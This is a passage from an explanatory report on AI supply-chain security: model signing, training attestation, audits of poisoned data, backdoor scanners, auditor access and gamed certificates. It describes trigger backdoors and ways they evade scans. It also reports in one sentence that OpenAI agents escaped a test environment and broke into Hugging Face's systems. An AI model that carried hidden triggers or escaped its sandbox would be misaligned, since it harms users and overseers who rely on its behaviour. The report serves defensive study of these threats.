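2. The program creates a private key and a public key for this one signature.
3. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's account. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
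4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which the developer can then discard.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry.
6. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file, which the developer publishes beside the model.

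To verify the model, the company gives its own program the model, the signature file and the account that should have signed it. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models the exact company address to check for. The program checks that the certificate names that account, that the signature matches the manifest and that the log contains the entry. It then recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files, and verification fails if any file differs from the manifest.

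Checking that a signature comes from the expected account matters as much as checking that it is mathematically valid. Anyone can sign an altered copy with their own account, and a program that accepts every valid signature will accept that copy.

The log's proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes of hashes. Suppose the log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. It combines them in pairs:

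a = H(h₁, h₂)

b = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(a, b)

To prove that the third entry is present, the log supplies h₄ and a. The company's program computes b from h₃ and h₄, computes the root from a and b, and compares the result with the log's root. Each proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

Discarding the private key prevents its later theft, but a thief who takes over the developer's account can still get a valid certificate and sign an altered model. The log does not prevent this, but it does leave a public entry that the real maker can discover. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is also meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. Log entries help only if someone reads them, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing program, advises makers to watch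 the log for their own identity.

Developers who don't want to use Sigstore's accounts can sign with ordinary keys or certificates, but they must then keep those keys safe. Sigstore's default signing algorithm, ECDSA, is not one of NIST's post-quantum standards, so developers will eventually have to replace it.

### How long signing and checking take

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed several open models on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Gemma-2b, at 14 gigabytes, took 1.4 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at about 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, partly because hashing slows sharply once the files no longer fit in memory. Creating and logging the signature added about half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds.

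A company that verifies a model only at download will miss any later tampering on its own server. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying the model again immediately before loading it into memory. This check delays each load, and the delays add up on a busy service that starts many copies of a model.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, tried to reduce the time hashing takes. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, can take up to 26 seconds when a processor works through the file in order. Their system splits the model into blocks and hashes them simultaneously on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. This was up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. Hashing on ordinary processors need not be as slow as that baseline, however. Meiklejohn's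 team used many of them at once to hash a 14-gigabyte model in under a second, so the time required is a poor reason for most companies to skip the check.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A model, like a dataset, can be poisoned before anyone signs it, so a model with the marmalade backdoor would pass every check.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim a model's maker can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. The signature ties each claim to its signer, but a signed claim can still be false. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

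CoSAI proposes to deal with false claims by letting users decide which signers to trust and drop any that prove dishonest. This gives makers a reason to be careful, but users can act only after someone discovers the problem. A backdoor with a rare trigger may stay hidden for years, and an honest maker may not know about it either.

An insider could change a model after training ends but before anyone signs it, so CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, which protects users from later changes but not from earlier changes made inside the company.

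### Where the comparison with software fails

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that models need the protections that software packages have, because users face similar attacks and currently have to trust a publisher's description of a model. They acknowledge the opposing view that these are not the most urgent problems with open models, that the tools are changing too fast to standardise, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. Their timings answer the objection about overhead, but only for signatures. Because the tools are still changing, they suggest that hubs introduce signing first, so that it does not depend on any particular training library.

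A programmer can also check a software package by reading its source code for malicious lines, then building the program and comparing it with the published one. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) report that automated tests can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte. A model has nothing comparable to read. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights", or parameters. In a model with the marmalade backdoor, no single parameter would stand out as the cause.

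Rebuilding a model is harder too. The Australian guidance suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can rebuild the model and compare hashes. This may work for a small fine-tuning run, but for a large model the user would need a lot of computing power, as well as training data that the maker often keeps secret.

Cryptography may eventually let a maker prove how it trained a model. Some existing methods require the maker to show all the training data to the person checking. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, but in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that were practical for large models.

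A more modest proposal is for a model's maker to publish a short cryptographic commitment to its dataset. The maker could later prove that a particular document was or was not included, without revealing the others. If researchers found a poisoned web page, a company using the model could ask the maker whether the page was in the dataset and check the answer. The proof covers only the dataset, so the company would still need evidence that the maker trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

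The comparison with software is therefore a good reason to protect a model on its way to the user, but a signature cannot replace tests of how the delivered model behaves.

### Atlas and signed records of training

An attestation of training can provide some of the missing evidence about how a model was made. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, February 2025) describes a design that produces linked, signed records of a model from data preparation to deployment.

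Atlas runs each step inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's, cannot easily read or change. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running there. At the end of a step, Atlas signs a record of that software, the hashes of all inputs and outputs, and the operations performed. In simplified form, the record Rₖ of step k is

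Rₖ = signed(input hashes, output hash, operations, software and hardware, H(Rₖ₋₁))

The last term is the hash of the previous record, which links the two records. Anyone who alters an old record changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. A public log stores the records with the hashes of known good files and software.

Suppose the company hires a contractor to tidy its old office answers and a cloud provider to fine-tune the model on them. A verifier first checks who signed each record and whether the files match their expected hashes. It then checks that the right software ran, and traces the linked records back as far as the company's policy requires. If the contractor skipped the tidying, a record would be missing. If the cloud provider used different answers, the hash of its input would not match the hash of the contractor's output. But all these checks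 would still pass if the prankster had changed the printer's location to the fourth floor in the answers before the contractor received them.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning projects. One adapted BERT, a widely used language model, and covered the process from the downloaded model to deployment. The other adapted a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, using two base models on Intel processors. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8% in all their tests, mostly because creating the records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

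These tests were preliminary, and both involved fine-tuning fairly small models. The researchers note that support for attesting GPUs was still limited, which is a serious gap because developers train large models on GPUs. The design also assumes that the operators of the log and the verifiers are honest. The 8% figure is evidence that keeping such records is practical for a company's own fine-tuning, but it is of little use for estimating the overhead for the developer of a large model.

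### Signatures that do not survive compression

People who run models on their own computers often download a compressed copy. Quantization, the usual method, stores each parameter with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The compressed file has a different hash, so the original developer's signature does not match it. Whoever compressed the model, usually a third party, can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who produced the file, not whether they added a backdoor during compression.

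The company could settle this by compressing the original itself and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai studied how often people publish enough information to do so. In August 2026, they were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. The original parameters and other source material were available for 148 of them. None recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the compression), so none met the study's standard for an independent check.

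The environment matters because computers round numbers differently. Some calculate a × b + c in two steps and round after each, while others round only once:

two steps: round(round(a × b) + c)

one step: round(a × b + c)

Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, with a = 1.3, b = 0.8 and c = −1. The two-step method rounds the product, 1.04, to 1.0 before adding c and gives 0, while the one-step method gives 0.04. Real computers keep many more digits, but a small difference can still change how the compression program scales a block of parameters, and so change the file.

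The result of 0 out of 198 reflects poor record-keeping more than any technical barrier. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the number of bits for each part, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform tested, with a negligible loss of quality (perplexity rose by 0.06%).

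One proposal is that whoever compresses a model should sign a fuller manifest, listing the hash of the original parameters, the compression settings, the calibration data that guided the compression, the other files and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the compression and compare the hashes, so one volunteer could check a file for thousands of users.

An approximate comparison would be less secure. When Liu and Tsai allowed for ordinary rounding differences, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the parameters could escape detection, and a targeted change also escaped. Even exact recreation doesn't protect against malicious original parameters, because an untampered compression will reproduce the problem.

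The Australian guidance suggests compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a downloaded model, because removing or changing parameters can disrupt malware hidden among them. But the maker's signature won't be valid for the changed file. The company should therefore verify the original before changing it, then sign the new file itself and include a record of the changes. CoSAI also recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses a model.

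### Signatures that cover only the weights

The files around a model can also change its output. A template arranges the user's question in the form the model expects, a wrapper program may edit the answer, and a settings file controls both. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested 15 language and image-reading models and showed that altered wrappers and settings could change the answers users saw without any change to the model. An attacker could add altered files to a genuine model and upload the bundle again. If the maker signed only the weights, the signature would still be valid.

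The manifest in the OpenSSF format can already list every file in the model's folder. If it does, a changed template would fail verification just as a changed parameter would. Tampering can still go undetected when a maker signs only some of the files, or when the wrapper comes from somewhere else, such as a code-sharing site or an example notebook. Fuller signing would cover everything the system loads, and the loading program would reject any file missing from the manifest. The company should also sign and check its own system prompt and the software that links the assistant to the expenses system, since neither came from the model's maker.

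### Lists of components and the Australian guidance

Even a company that verifies every file may not know what its systems contain. A software bill of materials lists the libraries in a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds information such as the model's training data sources and known limitations. When researchers report a flaw in a library, a company with such lists can search them in minutes instead of having to ask every team and supplier. The Australian guidance gives an example from 2024, when attackers compromised a published AI library and users who installed it got software that mined cryptocurrency without their knowledge.

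The person who fills in a bill of materials can forget a component or leave it out on purpose, and a supplier may not know everything about its own suppliers. Signing the list makes its author accountable for it, and records like those in Atlas could help verify parts of it automatically.

The Australian guidance, which dates from October 2025 and was last revised on 5 March 2026, tells organisations to require and keep both kinds of list. It also advises them to:

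- hold data from outside on an isolated system until tests are complete;
- write security requirements and audit rights into contracts;
- make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents;
- prepare a plan for responding to an attack on the AI supply chain.

The guidance lets each organisation decide which measures to put first. It is aimed at large organisations and government, and a company with two IT staff could not do everything on the list. Pinning versions and refusing pickle files would be a sensible start, because neither needs the maker's cooperation.

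### Who signs and who checks

Few developers signed their models before the OpenSSF format existed. Hugging Face offered an older method, in which publishers sign each upload with a key they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models on the site were signed this way. The Python Package Index, the main library of Python software, dropped a similar option because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a library of Java packages, requires all publishers to sign their packages. Few developers adopted signing when it was optional and added work, which is one reason Sigstore avoids long-lived keys.

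Some large makers have since started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signs its Granite models. Checking has lagged behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study of how servers fetch models, found that checking signatures on downloaded models was still manual. One tool for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, can check a model's signature before the program that uses it starts, but only if an administrator has marked that program.

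Users often ignore more obvious warnings as well. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026, for example because loading them could run code. Over 5,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, referred to 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in more than 21,000 places. The flagged models had also spread into 419 fine-tuned versions, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face.

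One small model that labels text as positive or negative was stored in an unsafe file format and had over 655,000 downloads. Projects referred to it 594 times, 82 applications used it, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe format.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how projects use the flagged models, starting from 1,156 Python files. None of the recurring code patterns checked the model's origin. Developers commonly relied on their libraries' default settings or switched off the available protections.

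These figures measure exposure, not attacks. A flagged model may not be malicious, and a name in a program does not prove that anyone ran it. The method looks for common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers. Still, the results suggest that more signatures will make little difference if checking them remains optional. Loaders that verify signatures and refuse unsafe formats by default would protect people who never think about signatures or file formats.

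### The burden on small makers

Critics could object that these controls favour large firms. A student who publishes a model as a hobby has no legal department, security team or protected hardware for recording the training. If companies accept only models with full documentation, they may stop using the student's work, however good it is.

Signing alone adds little work. The software is free, a small model takes seconds to sign, and Sigstore removes the need to look after a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could sign models by default during upload, since publishers already have to log in. The main drawback may be reduced privacy, because the public log records the account that signed. A publisher who wants to stay anonymous could use an ordinary key instead, but would have to protect it.

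The objection is stronger for attestations and bills of materials, which take more work. Atlas needs particular hardware, and somebody has to maintain the records. Technical improvements also won't make unknown makers recognisable to buyers. A valid signature only confirms who signed, so a signature from NVIDIA reassures buyers because they already know the company. The Australian advice to use reputable providers also favours well-known ones, and CoSAI itself presents a larger market share as a benefit for makers who invest in security.

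Signatures can also help small makers by preventing others from passing off altered models as theirs and by letting them build a reputation under one identity. A small project that publishes its data and training code may give buyers more to check than a large firm that keeps both secret. Buyers can limit the unfairness by matching their demands to the risk. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that banks and hospitals might verify every stage, while a research group might check only the published model. The company could reasonably accept the student's signed model for sorting brochures from invoices, but ask for much more before letting any model approve a payment.

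## Audits of data, models and the process that made them

A valid signature does not show whether the student's model contains a backdoor. Before letting any model approve payments, the company would want someone to examine the model, its data and how people built it.

### What counts as an audit

An audit checks data, a model or a process against stated criteria. When a supplier offers a company an "audited" model, the label means little until the company knows what the auditor examined, what would have counted as a failure, what the auditor had access to and how independent the auditor was. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor may publish an unwelcome result.

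An auditor can use a surface filter, but can also compare items with one another and ask who supplied them. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test questions, usually to measure ordinary ability. Alber's poisoned medical models scored as well as clean ones, so a good score is not enough for an auditor looking for poison. An audit covers the system at one point in time, while monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

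| Object of the audit | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could find in the company assistant | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The old office answers, the handbook and the stored notes | Answers that put the printer on the wrong floor | A backdoor already present in the downloaded model |
| Model | The fine-tuned model's answers and parameters | A habit of rhyming when a question mentions marmalade | A false hotel limit in the handbook, which the model reads only when someone asks |
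| Process | Editing rights, logs, contracts and approvals | A contractor who can still edit the answers a year after finishing the job | Poison that entered while everyone followed the rules |

### Comparing training examples with one another

Checking training examples one at a time can miss poisoned ones, as in the Phantom Transfer study, so an auditor may compare the examples with one another instead. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested such comparisons in October on an attack that changes the labels but not the pictures.

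The study used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker changed 1,500 labels, or 3%. A model trained on the result classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint pattern covered the picture, but lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. A company that pays outsiders to label its data runs the same kind of risk. The auditor in the study had no examples known to be clean, and did not know the trigger pattern or which classes the attacker had chosen.

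One simple check converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that are similar for similar pictures. It then finds the 20 pictures with the closest features and calculates

disagreement = neighbours with a different label ÷ 20

A picture labelled "cat" looks suspicious if most of its neighbours have the label "dog".

The result depends heavily on which model supplies the features. Many published defences take them from a model trained on the suspect data. When Dey and Islam did this for an attack that labelled dogs as cats, the check had an AUC of 0.546, barely better than the 0.5 of guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels, the AUC was 0.967. With features from the original type of model trained on the correct labels, it was 0.995.

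The figure of 0.995 is useful only as an explanation, because a defender who had the correct labels would not need an audit. This type of model separates wrong labels from right ones almost perfectly unless it has learned from the wrong ones. A model trained on a dog labelled "cat" learns to place that dog among the cats, where the label no longer looks odd. For the same reason, the company should not rely on its fine-tuned assistant to check the answers the assistant was trained on.

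### Why better detection did not always give a safer model

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and trained a new model on the rest. Their best check compared each picture with the average features of every class, again using DINOv2. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| | Pictures deleted | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer, no defence | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
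| Trucks to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Trucks to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Dogs to cats, no defence | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dogs to cats, class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |
| Dogs to cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |

SPECTRE, an earlier defence, looks for poison in the features of the poisoned model. It stopped the attack on trucks, but only by deleting a fifth of the data. Neither defence stopped the attack on dogs. When images of dogs carry the pattern, even a model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of them for cats, so the attack's success rate could not have fallen to zero, but 24.3% is well above that level.

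A method with a higher detection score could also leave the model more vulnerable to the attack. Confident Learning, a published method for finding wrong labels, had a slightly higher AUC on the dogs than the class averages (0.959 against 0.951). But after Dey and Islam deleted the same number of pictures with each method, the attack worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class averages.

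AUC reflects the average position of the wrong labels in the whole ranking, but the auditor deletes only the pictures at the top. The dataset has 48,500 correct labels, so an AUC of 0.959 means that on average about 2,000 of them rank as more suspicious than a wrong label, and an AUC of 0.951 means that about 2,400 do. Both averages are close to the 2,728 pictures that the auditor could delete, so the number of wrong labels deleted depends on how they are spread around the average. The class averages put more of the wrong labels at the very top and left a few very far down. On AUPRC, which gives the top of the ranking more weight, the class averages scored 0.727 and Confident Learning scored 0.353.

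Catching more poisoned data does not always weaken the attack. In a test where the attacker chose labels to evade the class averages, one check caught 45% of the wrong labels and another caught 28.4%, but the attack's success rate after retraining differed by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. An audit report that gives only a detection score therefore omits the most useful number, how often the attack still works on the retrained model.

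The attacker's knowledge matters too. When the attacker tried to evade the class-average check on the dog data, the check found 1.4% of the wrong labels under a strict limit on false alarms. The cruder count of disagreeing neighbours found 58.5% of the same labels. A count out of 20 has only 21 possible values, which leaves an attacker little room for small adjustments. Dey and Islam do not claim that either check would withstand a determined attacker. Their attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to.

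These results come from one attack on small photographs. Comparison within a collection also can't reveal a false claim that is repeated consistently throughout it. If the prankster changed the printer's location in all the old office answers, those answers would agree with each other, and the auditor would need an outside reference, such as a floor plan or a visit to the fourth floor.

### Why questions rarely uncover a backdoor

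The company could try to audit the model by asking it a large number of questions. Suppose a share q of realistic test questions contains the trigger. The chance that N independently chosen questions all miss it is

(1 − q)^N

If the word "marmalade" triggers a backdoor and appears in one question in a million, an auditor who asks 10,000 questions will miss the backdoor 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the auditor needs about 3/q questions, where q is the fraction of questions that contain the trigger. Here that is three million.

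An auditor could instead try every word in the dictionary. With 50,000 words this takes 50,000 questions, which is easy for a computer, but trying every two-word phrase takes 2.5 billion. A trigger also does not have to be a particular phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model whose backdoor activates only when a user both claims a link with the federal government and asks for a view on policy.

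Even when a question contains the trigger, the auditor has to notice that something is wrong with the answer. Anyone would notice if an answer about expenses rhymed, but one that gives a hotel limit $20 too high looks normal. These difficulties have led researchers to look for backdoors in a model's parameters and internal activity.

### Looking for a backdoor in the parameters

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a method for auditing image classifiers using LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. The auditor needs the model's parameters and a small set of clean, labelled pictures, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger.

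Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits has a backdoor that makes it read any digit as a 7 when there is a dot in the corner. The parameters already contain a shortcut to "7", so pushing the model further towards that answer should take only a small change, in a direction that fits the existing parameters. The auditor trains a separate adapter for each of the ten digits and measures two things:

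energy = size of the change ÷ size of the original parameters

alignment = cosine of the angle between the change and the original parameters

Each measurement is then restated as a distance from the median class, and the score is

score = alignment − energy

The class with the highest score is the suspected target. The auditor scores the classes twice, once with the clean pictures and once with pictures generated from the model. If both rounds give the same suspect, the method flags that class; otherwise it returns a short list of suspected classes.

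In tests on four image collections and four types of classifier, the top-scoring class was the attacker's target 86.7% of the time, compared with 80% for the best competing method. In one set of tests, the two versions agreed on about 70% of the backdoored models, and when they agreed they were right 98.4% of the time.

In these tests, however, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of one dataset with ten classes, the method named about three classes on average and included the right one 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for three classes picked at random. Both versions of the method also missed the target on three of the four types of classifier when the attack left every label correct.

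Arazzi and Nocera also ran the method on 48 clean models, and it raised an alarm for 25% of them. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, an auditor who checked a hundred models would get about 25 false alarms and at most one real one. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to reject a model without checking it further. The false alarm rate was 41.7% for models with ten classes and 8.3% for models with more, so the method would probably work badly on the company's mail classifier, which has only two. In its current form, the method can't audit the assistant, because a language model has no short list of classes to try.

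### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for backdoors in language models by extracting poisoned examples they have memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so this approach may not work on every backdoor.

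Their own method needs no memorised examples. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The training uses around 10,000 ordinary questions. The auditor then puts new questions to both models and calculates

score of a question = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

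If a model has been trained to rhyme whenever a question mentions marmalade, an imitation of it trained only on ordinary questions that never mention marmalade learns to answer normally but not to rhyme. The two models therefore differ most on questions about marmalade. They may also differ somewhat on questions about jam, which would give the auditor a clue without the exact trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of test questions in this way for each of eight backdoored models. They scored the top ten groups in each ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The rankings scored between about 0.3 and 0.8, compared with about 0.02 or less for random order. Another language model wrote the questions without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection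 would contain them. A trigger made of random characters may have few topics close to it. Ranking the questions for a clean model also produces a top ten, so someone has to read them and judge whether they suggest a backdoor.

Some backdoors have passed published scanners, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

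Another reason for developers to examine activations is that capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore moved towards tools for monitoring internal activity. These tools already help, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

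### How much access an auditor needs

All of these inspection methods need the model's parameters, which many developers keep secret. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested in November whether an auditor can make up for limited access by asking more questions or using more computing power.

Small neural networks were trained to carry out three audits, and the experiments varied what each network could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. The lowest level of access was to the audited model's answers, followed by the probabilities behind them and then the activations in each layer. In the fairness audit, the network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the manipulation audit, it had to detect when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response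 to another. In the lie audit, it judged whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie.

| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the network is large enough | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest networks |
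| Lies | The first layer adds 0.13 to the AUC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies adds 0.17 without layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 to the AUC |

The fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and more outputs improve the estimate. In the manipulation audit, the developer's false response was plausible, and an auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers lose.

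For detecting lies, access to the model's layers and more data could partly replace each other. On average, 3,000 replies without any layers gave an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 replies with one layer. Combining 3,000 replies with one layer gave 0.98. A developer that wants to protect its secrets could therefore reveal only the layer nearest the output with very little loss of accuracy on this task, but the same restriction would weaken an audit for manipulation.

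The networks were much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on others, and on one kind it was close to chance. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the networks learned details that applied only to the kind in their training data. An auditor who tests a backdoor detector only on familiar backdoors could be overconfident for the same reason.

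None of the three tasks involved looking for a backdoor, so the figures do not show how much access finding one would require. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise that comes closer. One team of auditors uncovered a model's hidden objective using its parameters and training data, while another team that could only send the model questions failed to find it.

### Auditing the process

A process auditor examines how people collected the data, trained the model and approved the result. At the company, the auditor could compare the list of people who can edit the old office answers with a list of current employees. The auditor might also pick ten recent changes to the handbook and ask who approved each one, or upload a harmless file with a bad signature to see whether the server rejects it. None of these checks requires access to the model's parameters.

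The company cannot inspect the developer's process directly, so it depends on attestations or on an auditor whom the developer lets in. The developer's terms can limit what even a trustworthy auditor learns and reports. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

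### Certificates and test data the maker could foresee

Cryptography lets an auditor check a model that stays secret. The maker publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes the auditor's test. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a correct proof can still certify a bad model if the maker sees the test data before committing.

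Suppose an insurer saves money by refusing claims, and a regulator requires its model to decide at least 95% of test claims correctly. If the insurer knows the test claims, it can produce a model that decides those correctly and refuses nearly everything else. In similar experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The attack could work even when the model's maker knew only a small part of the test data. The experiments mostly used decision trees, a simple type of model, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

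Proof of correct training would not have helped, because the insurer can follow the approved training procedure exactly and still manipulate the training data. Ordinary statistical comparisons of the training and test data also failed to reveal the manipulation. The team examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because their designers allowed for public test data.

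The remedy is to change the order of the steps:

1. The maker commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test examples at random and reveals them.
3. The maker proves how the committed model performs on those examples.

The auditor also needs enough examples. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, n the number of test examples and δ a margin for bad luck. The auditor passes the model if its measured error is at most t + δ. A standard result in statistics says that

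chance that the measured error is off by more than δ ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

A model whose true error is above t + 2δ can pass only if the measurement is off by more than δ. With 10,000 examples and a margin δ of 2 percentage points, the chance of this is below 0.1%. If t is 5%, the certificate supports the claim that the true error is at most 9%. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound on that chance takes four times as many examples.

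This guarantee holds only if the test examples are correctly labelled and resemble the cases the model will handle in use. The maker must not be able to predict the examples, so the auditor cannot reuse any that an earlier audit revealed. The maker must also keep using the committed model, which it can show by attaching a proof to each answer.

Even when all the conditions hold, a certificate of accuracy is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because a random sample of invoices will rarely contain the trigger. The model could approve 95% of invoices correctly, as certified, and the dishonest supplier could still get every inflated invoice approved by including the trigger phrase.

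### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that pays for its own audit can hire someone else next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. This pressure would mostly disappear if buyers paid instead. But a single buyer rarely has the power to demand a developer's parameters, and many buyers might each pay for the same audit. A common fund that every developer pays into would avoid both problems, as long as someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

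An auditor who works inside a company sees more but depends on the company's goodwill, so greater access can mean less independence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo has a team of six for four months.

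OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

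A voluntary agreement also leaves the developer free to choose its assessors and to stop inviting them. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's release or even its training. Auditors who passed a bad model could lose their licence, but how much this deterred them would depend on how often the regulator checked their work.

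### Repeating an audit after a change

An audit covers only the exact file the auditor examined, so the report should include the file's hash. The findings may no longer apply after fine-tuning. Help Net Security describes a backdoor that stays dormant until a user customises the model, so a scan of the original download would show ordinary behaviour. The company should therefore audit the assistant after fine-tuning, even if someone has already audited the parent model.

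A full audit after every small change would be too expensive for most companies. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic tests on every new version and save full audits for larger changes, such as a different parent model, a new source of training data or permission to pay claims. Permission to pay claims does not change the model's parameters, but it greatly increases the harm a backdoor could do. Changes to the system prompt or search component need tests of the whole assistant, because an audit of the model alone would not cover them.

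A maker who can repeat an audit until the model passes has a better chance of getting a bad model through. If each audit has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a bad model, 100 attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to as much as about 10%. The auditor should therefore draw new test examples for each attempt and publish the number of failed attempts along with the final result.

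## Monitoring for drift

The behaviour of the company's assistant can change after an audit even if the model stays the same, because suppliers send different mail, employees ask different questions and the handbook grows. Drift monitoring means measuring such changes regularly and raising an alarm when they become large.

### Kinds of drift

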